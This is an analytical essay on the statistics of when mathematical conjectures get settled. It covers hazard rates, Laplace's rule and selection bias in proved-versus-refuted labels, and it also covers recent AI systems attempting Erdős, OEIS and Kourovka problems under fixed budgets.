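For their final fit, Hisano and Sornette excluded conjectures that were settled in under 20 years or had been open for less than 20, because they thought the list was least complete there. That left 42 settled conjectures and 80 open ones. With $a = 0.02$, the hazard rate is $0.02 \times 42/80$, or 0.0105, almost exactly what they got from simulations. If they had kept all 144 conjectures, the same formula would have given a rate of 0.014 and a half-life of 49 years instead of 69.

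Newer data provide a rough check on these numbers. The number of open conjectures should fall with age at a rate of $a + \lambda$, or 3% a year. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 12,151 records of research problems, and its sources list nearly all of them as open or make no current claim about them. Among the records with a known date, 260 are from the 1970s and 869 are from the 2010s, which is a growth rate of 3.0% a year. The agreement may be a coincidence, since only 28% of the records have a date and the sources may favor recent problems.

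A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this distortion because it compares conjectures at the same age, regardless of how many were posed in each century. It cannot correct for a hazard rate that changes from one century to the next. Hisano and Sornette's constant rate makes sense if conjectures and mathematicians grow in number together, so that each open conjecture gets about the same attention as before.

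### Does a conjecture's age matter?

With a constant hazard rate, a conjecture open for 300 years has the same 1% chance of being settled next year as one posed yesterday. Most people would guess that the older conjecture is harder.

Lipton and Regan, two computer scientists, turned this guess into a calculation in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019). If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 75% chance that it has not reached the last quarter, which means it will last at least another third of its current age. A conjecture that has been open for 87 years would have a 75% chance of staying open for another 29. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance is about the same, $0.99^{29}$, or 74.7%. But for a conjecture that has been open for 300 years, the random-moment argument gives a 75% chance of staying open for another century, while the constant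 rate gives 37%.

Lipton and Regan left the conflict open. One plausible explanation is that conjectures differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all new conjectures have a hazard rate of 5% a year and half have 0.5%, so the average rate starts at 2.75%. After 50 years, 8% of the easier group are still open, compared with 78% of the harder group, so a conjecture that is still open has about a nine in ten chance of being a hard one. The average rate among the open conjectures has dropped to 0.9%, although no individual conjecture has become harder.

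Hisano and Sornette also fitted distributions whose hazard rates eventually fall with a conjecture's age, but the historical data were too sparse to distinguish these from a distribution with a constant rate.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to let the rate fall. Start with complete ignorance about the yearly chance $p$ of a solution, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ years without a solution, the chance of one in the next year is

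$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The rule gives P versus NP, which is 55 years old in 2026, a probability of 1/57, or 1.8%. It gives the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, 0.6%. A brand-new conjecture gets 50%, which is far too high for one that experts already consider hard. The probability is below 1% for conjectures more than 98 years old.

The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Take a conjecture that has been open for 50 years and ask for the chance that someone settles it in the next 50. Treating the half-century as a single trial gives 33%. Ten-year trials give 45%, one-year trials give 49.5%, and ever shorter trials approach 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the limit. After $T$ years without a solution, the chance of no solution in the next $t$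 years is

$$\frac{1}{1+t/T}.$$

Lipton and Regan's random-moment argument leads to the same formula, which implies that the median remaining wait equals the conjecture's current age. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version still overestimates the chance of an early resolution when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Most serious conjectures meet both conditions in their first decade.

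In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test of the original rule. He compiled 206 open conjectures with the years they were posed, and gave each a probability of $1/(n+2)$ of being settled in the next year, based only on its age of $n$ years. The code is in NunoSempere's *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*. Sempere planned to compare the predicted number of settlements with the actual number, but does not appear to have published a score.

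The design is better than a search through old records because the list was fixed while every conjecture on it was open, so nobody could add a conjecture after its solution had made it famous. But a few years may not be enough to distinguish Laplace's rule from a constant hazard rate. If, for simplicity, all 206 conjectures were 60 years old, Laplace's rule would predict about 13 settlements over four years, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 if settlements are independent. A constant 1% hazard rate would predict 8. A count of 10 or 11 would be unsurprising under either.

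A more informative test would compare young conjectures with old ones. Laplace's rule gives a 20-year-old conjecture more than seven times the chance of being settled in a given year that it gives a 160-year-old one, whereas a constant rate gives both the same chance. This comparison would also be less affected by a sudden change in how fast all conjectures are settled, such as the one that followed.

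### The constant rate after 2026

Thomas Bloom's Erdős list makes a before-and-after comparison possible. On October 31, 2025 it had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open, according to Sawhney and Sellke's section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). If a typical problem on the list was about 50 years old, then the average hazard rate up to that point was

$$\frac{\ln(1105/685)}{50} \approx 0.0096,$$

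or about 1% a year. (The typical age is a guess, but 40 or 60 years would only change the rate to 1.2% or 0.8%.)

Yao and colleagues found solutions to 40 Erdős problems dated between January and September 2026. That is 5.8% of the 685 in nine months, a hazard rate of about 8% a year. At 1% a year, there would have been about five. Some of the 40 may have been added to the list after October 2025, and a few solutions still await full checking. But Yao and colleagues may also have missed some solutions, because they were collecting problems for a benchmark rather than counting every solution. The errors would have to be large to explain an eightfold increase.

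The increase also seems to have come mostly in the summer. Across all their sources, Yao and colleagues found 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, 34 in the first six months and 76 in the next three. They counted only solved problems, so their data don't give a hazard rate. The rise from about 6 a month to 25 may partly reflect their choice of sources, which included public releases of AI solutions. AI systems received credit for the key mathematics in half of the 110.

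Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, counted AI-assisted papers instead. The share of new mathematics preprints that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems, 510 of which the authors claimed to have resolved. A language model extracted the claims from the papers and nobody checked the mathematics, so they should not be treated as 510 new labels. The oldest record marked resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, posed in 1913 and proved by Trygve Nagell in 1948, and the Erdős–Szemerédi sum-product conjecture appears twice.

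Of the 329 conjectures with a known posing year, 68 were posed before 1990 and 36 in 2026, so people and AI systems were working on conjectures only months old as well as ones that had been open for decades. Neither Laplace's rule nor a constant rate would have predicted a burst of solutions to old problems, because a conjecture's age contains no information about when better tools will arrive.

This undermines the Kaplan–Meier curves too. A curve built on data up to 2020 estimates how conjectures fared at age 50 or 100 when humans did nearly all the work. A conjecture that reaches age 50 in 2030 will face different conditions. If the hazard rate depends on the calendar year, the curve still describes the past fairly well, but extending it into the future requires a separate forecast of how fast mathematics will progress.

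Forecasters seem to have expected some acceleration already. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was 2059, which implied a 50% chance within 34 years. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year would give 29% over the same period, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula would give 17%.

Assuming that the hazard rate will stay at 8% would be just as risky. If AI systems solve the easier problems first, the rate among the remaining ones will fall, as it did in the example with two levels of difficulty. If new models keep solving problems that earlier ones couldn't, the rate may stay high or rise further. Nine months of data is too little to tell which will happen.

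This difference strongly affects how many conjectures a benchmark needs. For an expected 100 labels within five years, it would need predictions on about 2,050 conjectures at a hazard rate of 1%, but only about 300 at 8%. If the rate stayed at 8% for one year and then returned to 1%, it would need about 880.

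## Which conjectures get settled, and how does that skew the labels?

A benchmark that starts with 2,000 open conjectures may eventually collect a hundred labels, but those hundred will not be a random sample. Suppose 70 out of 100 conjectures are true, and over the next decade mathematicians settle 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. They prove 7 and refute 9. Anyone who looked only at these 16 labels would estimate that 44% of the conjectures are true instead of 70%, even though every label is correct.

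The skew also affects scores. A predictor that gave all 100 conjectures a 70% chance would have an average Brier score of about 0.32 on the settled ones, worse than the 0.25 for a predictor that always gave 44%. Over all 100 conjectures, the first predictor would do better, scoring 0.21 against 0.28. Training on the settled labels would therefore make a good predictor worse.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of conjectures that are true, $a$ the chance that a true one is settled by some date, and $b$ the same chance for a false one. A fraction $\pi a$ of all conjectures is then proved and a fraction $(1-\pi)b$ refuted, so the share of true statements among the settled ones is

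$$\pi_s = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi) b}.$$

The formula is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the example, multiplying the odds of 70 to 30 by 1/3 gives 7 to 9. The skew depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. If mathematicians settled 1% of the true conjectures and 1% of the false ones, there would be few labels but no skew. If they settled 30% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, there would be three times as many labels as in the example, but the share of true ones would still be 44%.

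Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) describes the usual example, in which a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. Similarly, doctors may order a definitive test only for certain patients, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of the resulting "verification bias" back to 1983. While a single judge decides whether to release each defendant, many people's decisions affect whether a conjecture gets a label.

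### From an idea to a label

Someone has to think of the question, write it down, keep it from being forgotten, work on it, settle it and record the answer. Some questions drop out at each stage.

People tend to think of questions that earlier results suggest. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from group theory. Many groups have exactly one "maximal locally soluble normal subgroup", but three mathematicians constructed a group with infinitely many. This led Boris Plotkin to ask whether a group could have more than one but only finitely many. He might never have thought of the question without that construction. Countless other statements of similar length have never occurred to anyone.

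People often test a conjecture before writing it down. This removes false statements with small counterexamples, so written conjectures are probably true more often than the guesses people start with. For example, in 2013 a mathematician named Kohl asked online how many different results you can get by multiplying $n$ elements of a group in every possible order. He suspected that every number from 1 to $n!$ was possible, and he had confirmed this by computer for small $n$. If a small case had failed, he would presumably have asked something else.

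Many questions are forgotten even after someone writes them down. Paul Erdős scattered his over more than 1,000 papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, and nobody had collected them all before Thomas Bloom started his website in 2023. Lists of famous conjectures, by contrast, tend to miss the ones that someone settled quickly, as Hisano and Sornette suspected of their own list.

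Conjectures also get uneven attention. Erdős's prizes for solving his problems ranged from $10 to thousands of dollars. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because AI systems now solve them. Mathematicians also choose whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Most believed the unit distance conjecture until OpenAI's model refuted it in 2026. If nearly everyone is trying to prove a conjecture, a false one can stay open because few people are looking for a counterexample. The chance $b$ therefore depends partly on what mathematicians believe, which complicates using the labels to grade those beliefs.

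Finally, someone has to record the answer. Erdős himself settled problem 333 in a 1977 paper, but Bloom's site still listed it as open in December 2025. Late records like this one make it hard to count new solutions. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 119 changes to "resolved" between January and September 2026, but Yao and colleagues found only 40 Erdős problems solved in those months. Some of the difference is probably rediscovered old solutions, but some may be new solutions that Yao and colleagues missed, in which case the hazard rate in 2026 was higher than 8% a year.

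### When one example is enough

The Kourovka Notebook is a collection of open problems in group theory that has appeared every few years since 1965. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014), an online edition updated into October 2026, includes Deaconescu's conjecture that a finite group is solvable if at least half of its elements have the same order. The order of an element is the number of times you have to repeat it to get back to where you started. A group is solvable if you can build it in stages from groups in which $xy$ always equals $yx$.

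Tae Young refuted this in a letter dated January 9, 2026, and the argument is short. An icosahedron, the solid with 20 triangular faces, has 60 rotations. One of them does nothing, 15 have order 2, 20 have order 3 and 24 have order 5. They form a group that is not solvable. Now take lists of $N$ rotations and combine two lists by combining the rotations in each position. These lists also form a group that is not solvable. A list has order 30 exactly when it contains at least one rotation of each of the orders 2, 3 and 5, and a long random list almost always does. For example, 45 of the 60 rotations do not have order 2, so the share of lists with no rotation of order 2 is $(45/60)^N$. Counting the other cases in the same way, and correcting for lists that lack two or more of the orders, gives the share of lists with order 30:

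$$1-\left(\tfrac{45}{60}\right)^N-\left(\tfrac{40}{60}\right)^N-\left(\tfrac{36}{60}\right)^N+\left(\tfrac{25}{60}\right)^N+\left(\tfrac{21}{60}\right)^N+\left(\tfrac{16}{60}\right)^N-\left(\tfrac{1}{60}\right)^N.$$

With five rotations in each list, this is already 57%. One group was enough to refute the conjecture, but a proof would have had to cover every finite group.

A claim that something exists tends to be easier to prove than to refute. Plotkin asked whether a certain kind of group exists, and van Doorn and colleagues answered yes by constructing a group with exactly two of the subgroups in question. Answering no would have required an argument about all groups. Six of the eight problems in their paper, all solved by an AI system, needed only examples of some kind, and the answers included both yes and no.

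A dataset should therefore record whether each conjecture is universal ("every") or existential ("some"). Bloom's database does something similar for a few open problems. Willems counts 25 marked "falsifiable", meaning that a finite counterexample could refute them, and 7 marked "verifiable", meaning that a finite example could prove them. For the 25 falsifiable problems, a computer search can only produce the label "refuted".

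None of this guarantees that false general claims get settled sooner. The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines, but it took 87 years to find. To see whether proofs or disproofs tend to come first, we need a list of conjectures chosen before anyone knew the answers.

### What happened to a list from 1965

The first issue of the Kourovka Notebook is close to ideal for this. Its editors fixed the list in advance, as Sempere did with his 206 conjectures, and they and their successors have reported on the same problems for six decades. The problems are numbered up to 90, but eleven numbers are missing. Khukhro and Mazurov explain that authors occasionally asked the editors to remove a problem because it was ill-conceived or no longer topical. A rough count of the rest gives 60 settled entries and 20 open ones, with one problem split between the two groups.

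Of the 60 settled entries, 28 have the answer no and 21 have the answer yes. Most of the others asked for a description of something or had several parts with different answers. The publication dates show how the balance changed:

| Answers published by the end of | Yes | No | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 1970 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 1980 | 17 | 22 | 44% |
| October 2026 | 21 | 28 | 43% |

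A dataset built from this list in 1967 would have had far too few positive answers. Nine of the ten early negative answers were counterexamples to general claims, as the asymmetry predicts. But with only 14 answers, the low share of positive answers in 1967 could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the questions supports this too. Among the 49 plain answers, about 36 were to questions of the form "Does every group of this kind have that property?" Mathematicians answered no to 23 of those and yes to 13. Another nine questions asked whether something exists, and six of the answers were yes. So an example was enough to settle 29 of these 45 questions. Most of the general claims may have been false, though, so this doesn't prove that examples are easier to find than general proofs.

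The list also shows selection by type of question, which has nothing to do with truth. Half of the 20 open entries are requests such as "Describe the automorphism group of a free solvable group", compared with 7 of the 60 settled ones. People may find it harder to agree that a description is complete than that a yes-or-no question has an answer. A truth predictor can't use these requests, so a dataset of yes-or-no labels leaves out a large part of what group theorists still want to know.

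Fixing a list in advance removes distortions from memory and late additions, but it doesn't make the list representative. The 1965 problems came mostly from Soviet algebraists, and being in the Notebook brought them attention that other questions didn't get. The 11 withdrawn problems may also have differed from the rest. David Hilbert's more famous list of 23 problems from 1900 is too small for statistics, and some items, such as his call to put physics on an axiomatic basis, have no yes-or-no answer.

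The Erdős list is larger, but its set of problems was never fixed. According to Willems, it grew by 229 problems between September 2025 and October 2026, and 54 problems were already solved when added. A researcher could still turn it into a fixed list by downloading today's version and ignoring later additions.

### Weighting by the chance of settlement

If each true conjecture has a 10% chance of being settled, then each one that mathematicians prove stands for ten true conjectures. If each false one has a 30% chance, each refuted conjecture stands for three and a third. In the opening example this gives

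$$\frac{7}{0.1} = 70 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9}{0.3} = 30,$$

which are the correct numbers. This is inverse-probability weighting. It works on average because a conjecture with chance $e$ of being settled appears in the data a fraction $e$ of the time and counts $1/e$ when it does, so its expected contribution is 1.

The method works well when the chance of settlement depends on features researchers can observe in both open and settled conjectures. For example, if mathematicians settle 40% of the number theory conjectures on a list and 10% of those in topology, a researcher can weight each settled conjecture by 2.5 in number theory and 10 in topology. This removes the skew toward number theory, as long as true and false conjectures within each field are equally likely to be settled.

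Statisticians call the labels missing at random if, among conjectures with the same observed features, truth has no effect on which ones are settled. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) uses the term "self-masking" for cases where a value helps determine whether it is observed. If false conjectures are easier to settle because they are false, the labels are self-masking and therefore missing not at random.

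Weighting by visible features can't correct this. In the example, mathematicians settled 16 of the 100 conjectures, so if all 100 look alike, the only rate a researcher can calculate is 16%. Dividing both 7 and 9 by 0.16 gives 44 true conjectures and 56 false ones, which repeats the original error. To find the separate rates of 10% for true conjectures and 30% for false ones, the researcher would already have to know how many of the 84 open conjectures are true.

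Recording more features may help, but mathematicians often know things that aren't in the dataset. For instance, they might start looking for a counterexample because of an unpublished calculation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for judges, who may see things in the courtroom that the data don't include.

Even if the chances of settlement are correct, the weighted estimate is noisy. The number of true conjectures that get settled averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the estimate of 70 has a standard error of 25. For conjectures with a 1% chance of settlement, each label would count as 100 conjectures.

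### Using the timing of proofs and refutations

Settlement dates contain information that the totals leave out, and a competing-risks model can use it. Medical researchers use these models for patients who might die of either heart disease or cancer. A conjecture can likewise stop being open through either a proof or a refutation, and the model estimates a separate rate for each. Conjectures that are still open are right-censored, and the time they have been observed counts toward both rates.

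A Kaplan–Meier curve can overstate the chance that a conjecture will be proved if a researcher treats refuted conjectures as if they had dropped out of sight while still open. Suppose that mathematicians refute 30 of 100 conjectures in the first decade and prove 35 of the remaining 70 in the second. After 20 years, 35% of the conjectures have been proved, but the curve would give a 50% chance of proof, as though half of the refuted conjectures would also be proved.

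But the two rates alone do not reveal how many conjectures are true. Suppose that true conjectures have a constant hazard rate $h_T$ and false ones $h_F$. At age $t$, the numbers of proofs and refutations per year, as shares of the original list, are

$$\pi h_T e^{-h_T t}\quad\text{and}\quad (1-\pi) h_F e^{-h_F t}.$$

At the start these are $\pi h_T$ and $(1-\pi)h_F$, so a low rate of proof could mean that few conjectures are true or that true ones are hard to prove. Here are two possibilities that look identical at first:

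| Per 100 conjectures | 70% true, $h_T$ = 1%, $h_F$ = 3% | 35% true, $h_T$ = 2%, $h_F$ = 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs per year at the start | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refutations per year at the start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Proofs per year after 50 years | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Refutations per year after 50 years | 0.20 | 0.45 |

After 50 years the two columns are easy to tell apart, because the false conjectures are running out in the left column and the true ones are running out in the right. So a long enough record could reveal $\pi$ if the hazard rates were constant.

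The estimates depend entirely on that assumption. If true conjectures vary in difficulty, mathematicians prove the easy ones first and the number of proofs per year falls quickly. In the model, such a fall means that true conjectures are running out, so the model would underestimate how many are left. A sudden change in tools, like the one in 2026, would also distort the estimates.

### Conjectures with no chance of being settled

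Suppose now that 40 of the 100 conjectures are beyond every method anyone will ever try. Each of the other 60 has a known, positive chance of being settled, and 45 of them are true. Perfect weighting gives 45 true conjectures and 15 false ones. It can't account for the 40 unsettled ones, because they have no labels to weight and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

A better formula wouldn't help, because mathematicians will settle the same conjectures on the same dates with the same answers whether all 40 are true or all 40 are false. Both possibilities produce identical data, so any calculation based on those data will give the same result for both and be wrong for at least one. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) discusses quantities like this, which no method can estimate. For this reason, the usual proofs that weighting works require every case to have at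 least some minimum chance of being observed, which statisticians call strict overlap.

Independent statements will certainly never be settled, and question 2.35 in the 1967 issue of the Kourovka Notebook turned out to be one. No one knows how many other conjectures will never be settled, and the number can't be worked out from the labels.

### What the labels can rule out

The share of conjectures that are true can still be bounded without assuming anything about why some are settled and others aren't. In the opening example, 84 conjectures are still open. If all of them are false, only the 7 proved ones are true. If all of them are true, the total is 91. So the true share is between 7% and 91%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning for the risk of extreme losses, where selective observation also leaves a range instead of a single estimate.

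These worst-case bounds also apply to scores. The predictor that gave every conjecture 70% will have a Brier penalty of 0.09 on each open conjecture that is true and 0.49 on each that is false, so its average over all 100 must lie between 0.13 and 0.46. That range is too wide to be of much use, because someone who always answers 50% is certain to get 0.25, and the predictor could score better or worse than that.

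Extra assumptions narrow the range. If false conjectures are at least as likely to be settled as true ones, the odds formula implies that at least 44% of all the conjectures are true. If false conjectures are also at most three times as likely to be settled, at most 70% are true. The first assumption is plausible for general claims that people have tried equally hard to prove and to refute. It may well be wrong for false conjectures that everyone believes.

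The other way to narrow the range is to wait. The real lists show how much difference this makes (counting only questions with a yes-or-no answer, as far as possible):

| | Yes | No | Open | Share of yes among answers | Possible share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 7 | 9 | 84 | 44% | 7% to 91% |
| Erdős problems, October 2026 | 336 | 139 | 645 | 71% | 30% to 88% |
| Kourovka problems from 1965 | 21 | 28 | 10 | 43% | 36% to 53% |

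The Erdős row leaves out 101 problems that Willems lists as solved in some other way, and it treats every unresolved problem as a yes-or-no question, though some are not. The 71% could mean that Erdős usually guessed correctly, or that his true conjectures were easier to settle than his false ones. The Kourovka share is much less uncertain because only ten questions remain open. Even if all ten are answered yes, the share will be only 53%, though narrowing the range this far took group theorists 61 years.

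## What changes when AI systems attempt conjectures by the hundred?

Nobody recorded how much effort went into the Kourovka problems that are still open. Dozens of group theorists may have tried and failed to solve some of them, and others may never have interested anyone. An AI system can put the same effort into every problem on a list, and a program can log each failure.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 on 492 open conjectures, mostly about sequences of whole numbers, with a budget of up to $50 for each. The model settled 147. The other 345 now have the same known history, because the model attempted each of them once and hit a limit, usually the $50. They are right-censored, like the open conjectures in a historical list, but the scale is dollars spent instead of years open.

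Giving every conjecture on the list the same budget removes the uneven attention that skews historical labels. But the model may still settle true and false conjectures at different rates, and we can't work out those rates from the counts of proofs and refutations.

The equal budget also didn't ensure equal effort on proof and refutation, because the model could submit either one and nothing fixed how it divided the $50 between them. If it rates a conjecture as probably true, it may spend nearly all the money looking for a proof, much as mathematicians put most of their effort into proving conjectures they believe. A researcher could avoid this by running two separate attempts, with $25 for a proof and $25 for a refutation.

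### What announced solutions leave out

Most AI solutions become public because a company or a mathematician announces a success. Terence Tao criticized this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote in *FrontierMath Erdős*: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They add that nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the AI attempted. Tao also objected that announcements often omit the cost and the amount of human help, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

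Unreported failures can also distort the share of conjectures that seem to be true. Refuting a conjecture that most experts believed is bigger news than proving it, and failed attempts to refute one aren't reported. The unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and Connes's rigidity conjecture all made news in 2026 because someone announced a refutation. A forecaster who took labels from the news might therefore conclude that famous conjectures are usually false.

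Announcements can also make the problems seem harder than they were. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website popularized them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He names three exceptions that were famous in their fields: the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183.

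### One agent on two lists

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe an early attempt to supply the missing failures. Their system at Google DeepMind, AlphaProof Nexus, searches for proofs in Lean:

1. Several copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro draft proofs, often with steps missing.
2. Lean reports errors in the drafts. AlphaProof, an earlier theorem prover, tries to prove or disprove the missing steps.
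3. A cheaper language model ranks the drafts, and the next round starts mainly from the most promising ones.
4. The search stops when Lean accepts a complete proof or when the budget runs out. For the Erdős problems, the limit was 3,000 working sessions.

The team ran this system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by early February 2026, and it settled nine (2.5%). It also settled 44 (9%) of the 492 OEIS conjectures that Adamczewski later reused.

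The researchers did not choose among the Erdős statements, although they acknowledge that volunteers may have favored problems that are easy to write in Lean. For the other list, they started with 2,649 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated theorem-proving. They later dropped eight for technical reasons. The 9% rate therefore applies to conjectures selected partly because they seemed within a theorem prover's reach, and the rate for the other 2,149 would probably be lower. Such conjectures may also be true more often than the rest.

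Even the number nine depends on what counts as a problem. The nine statements come from seven Erdős problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. Two others are still open, because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other. The status of the seventh, problem 741, depends partly on the definition of "density", a measure of the share of whole numbers a set contains. The agent refuted the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

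In five of the nine cases, the agent only had to construct one set of numbers or points with the right properties. This fits the pattern in the Kourovka problems, but it doesn't show whether true or false conjectures are easier to settle, because such a set could be a proof or a counterexample depending on how Erdős had phrased the question.

The team also tested simpler agents, but only on the nine statements that the full system had already settled. The simplest, which just alternates between Gemini and Lean, settled all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. It might also have settled some statements that the full system missed, but it wasn't tested on those.

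### What a larger budget finds

The failures went out of date quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Using Opus with a much simpler setup and at a similar cost per solution, Adamczewski got 147 solutions on the same list where AlphaProof Nexus had got 44. So Opus settled at least 103 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 26% and 22% of the list. A record of failure should therefore include the model as well as the budget.

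Adamczewski also drew a random subset of 100 conjectures and raised the limit to $200 per conjecture. The best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44% of them. Across all the runs, the share settled rose roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that continued, $2,000 per conjecture would settle about 54%, $20,000 would settle about 64%, and settling all of them would take around $80 million per conjecture. There is no reason to expect the trend to hold that far, but it suggests that a larger budget alone won't produce a complete set of labels soon.

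A random subset of the failures can also be used to estimate how many of them a larger budget would settle. Suppose a researcher has 345 failures at $50 each, chooses 50 at random, and spends $5,000 on each of those. If 15 are proved and 5 are refuted, the same effort on all 345 would yield about 104 proofs and 35 refutations. The researcher can add these estimates to the original counts without guessing how truth affected the first round. Only the conjectures that also resist the larger budget remain unaccounted for. Adamczewski's subset can't be used this way directly, because it wasn't chosen from the failures and the best result on it came from a different model.

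Nobody has reviewed all 492 Lean statements, and Adamczewski thinks some probably don't match the intended conjecture. A second checking program rejected the solutions to five conjectures because of a defect in the Lean statements. It also accepted two that the first checker had rejected after running out of computing resources. With the second checker's results, the total would be 144 instead of 147.

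The labels are also not independent. Of the 22 solutions that cost the most, 16 were proofs and 6 were refutations. Peter Bala had posed 11 of those 22 conjectures, and the models proved 10 of them. In nearly all of his, the claim is that two terms of a sequence differ by a multiple of a high power of a prime, and the proofs share many techniques. A predictor that learned to rate this one type of conjecture as likely true would look accurate on the whole group.

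The refutations show how far a counterexample can be from the small cases that people check first. Zhi-Wei Sun, who posed 37% of the whole list, considered sums of the form

$$n = \pi\big(k(k+1)\big) + \pi\big(m(m+1)/2\big),$$

where $\pi(x)$ here means the number of primes up to $x$. He conjectured that every $n$ above 2 can be written this way with positive whole numbers $k$ and $m$, and that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way. The number 51,156 also has exactly one solution, $k=16$ and $m=1119$. This refutes the conjecture as written, but the claim that every $n$ above 2 has a solution could still be true, so the two halves need separate labels.

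### The hardest Erdős problems

The OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the underlying sequence lists no references or links. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a harder test, so in August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site. He looked for those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to any of them deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

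Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, settled two, and the other four models settled none.

The model proved one of the two, problem 126, which concerns how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set. It refuted the other, problem 74. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and its chromatic number is the fewest colors needed to give joined points different colors. The conjecture in problem 74 was that a graph can have infinite chromatic number and still be very close to needing only two colors. Specifically, for any function $f(n)$ that grows to infinity, however slowly, there is such a graph in which you can make any $n$ points two-colorable by deleting at most $f(n)$ edges.

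A single function $f$ for which no such graph exists is enough to refute this conjecture. But showing that no graph exists requires an argument about every graph. GPT-6 Astra gave one, showing that three colors are always sufficient if $f$ grows slowly enough. So refuting a conjecture can require as general an argument as proving one.

Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five conjectures at a cost of over $220,000. Two of the extra three were proofs, and the third refuted problem 1, which dates from 1931. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that in any set of $n$ positive whole numbers with this property, the largest member is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra showed that, however small a fraction you choose, some set with this property has a largest member below that fraction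 of $2^n$.

Repeated attempts at the same problem show how much luck affects a single attempt. The model refuted problem 74 in six attempts out of six and proved problem 126 in four out of four. It refuted problem 1 in two attempts out of four, and proved problems 548 and 571 in only one out of three each. A single attempt at problem 548 would probably have failed.

The $300 limit was hard to enforce. OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software calculated its costs using an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. The first refutation of problem 1 came during the main run but cost $405 at the real prices, so it does not count toward the score. Recording the amount of computation along with its price would keep such labels comparable when prices change.

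Two features of the list affect what can be learned from its labels. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all the sums of pairs are different, and a single new idea might settle several of them. The list also has three conjectures about one question, which is how many colors are needed to color the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colors. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so, leaving aside logical independence, one of the three conjectures is true and two are false. The wording alone therefore lowers the share of true statements on the list.

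### More counterexamples than proofs

A random sample of newly posed conjectures gave a very different success rate. Jenne and colleagues started with 1,924 conjectures from recent preprints, chose 200 of the papers at random, and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted all 200 with the full paper and web access. A stronger version then tried the unresolved ones, starting from the first attempt but without web access, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest. The median costs of the three rounds add up to about $3.

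The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 63%, compared with 3% for Bloom's list at a hundred times the price. Part of the difference is that only language models checked these 125 answers, whereas Lean checked those for Bloom's list. Many conjectures in new papers are also easier, and Jenne and colleagues suggest that nobody has yet tried to answer some of them.

The studies differ in how their solutions divide between proofs and refutations:

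| | Proofs | Refutations |
|---|---|---|
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures, main run | 1 | 1 |
| The same 68, all attempts | 3 | 2 |
| 22 costliest OEIS solutions | 16 | 6 |
| 200 recent conjectures, first round | 33 | 49 |
| Second round | 11 | 15 |
| Third round | 11 | 6 |

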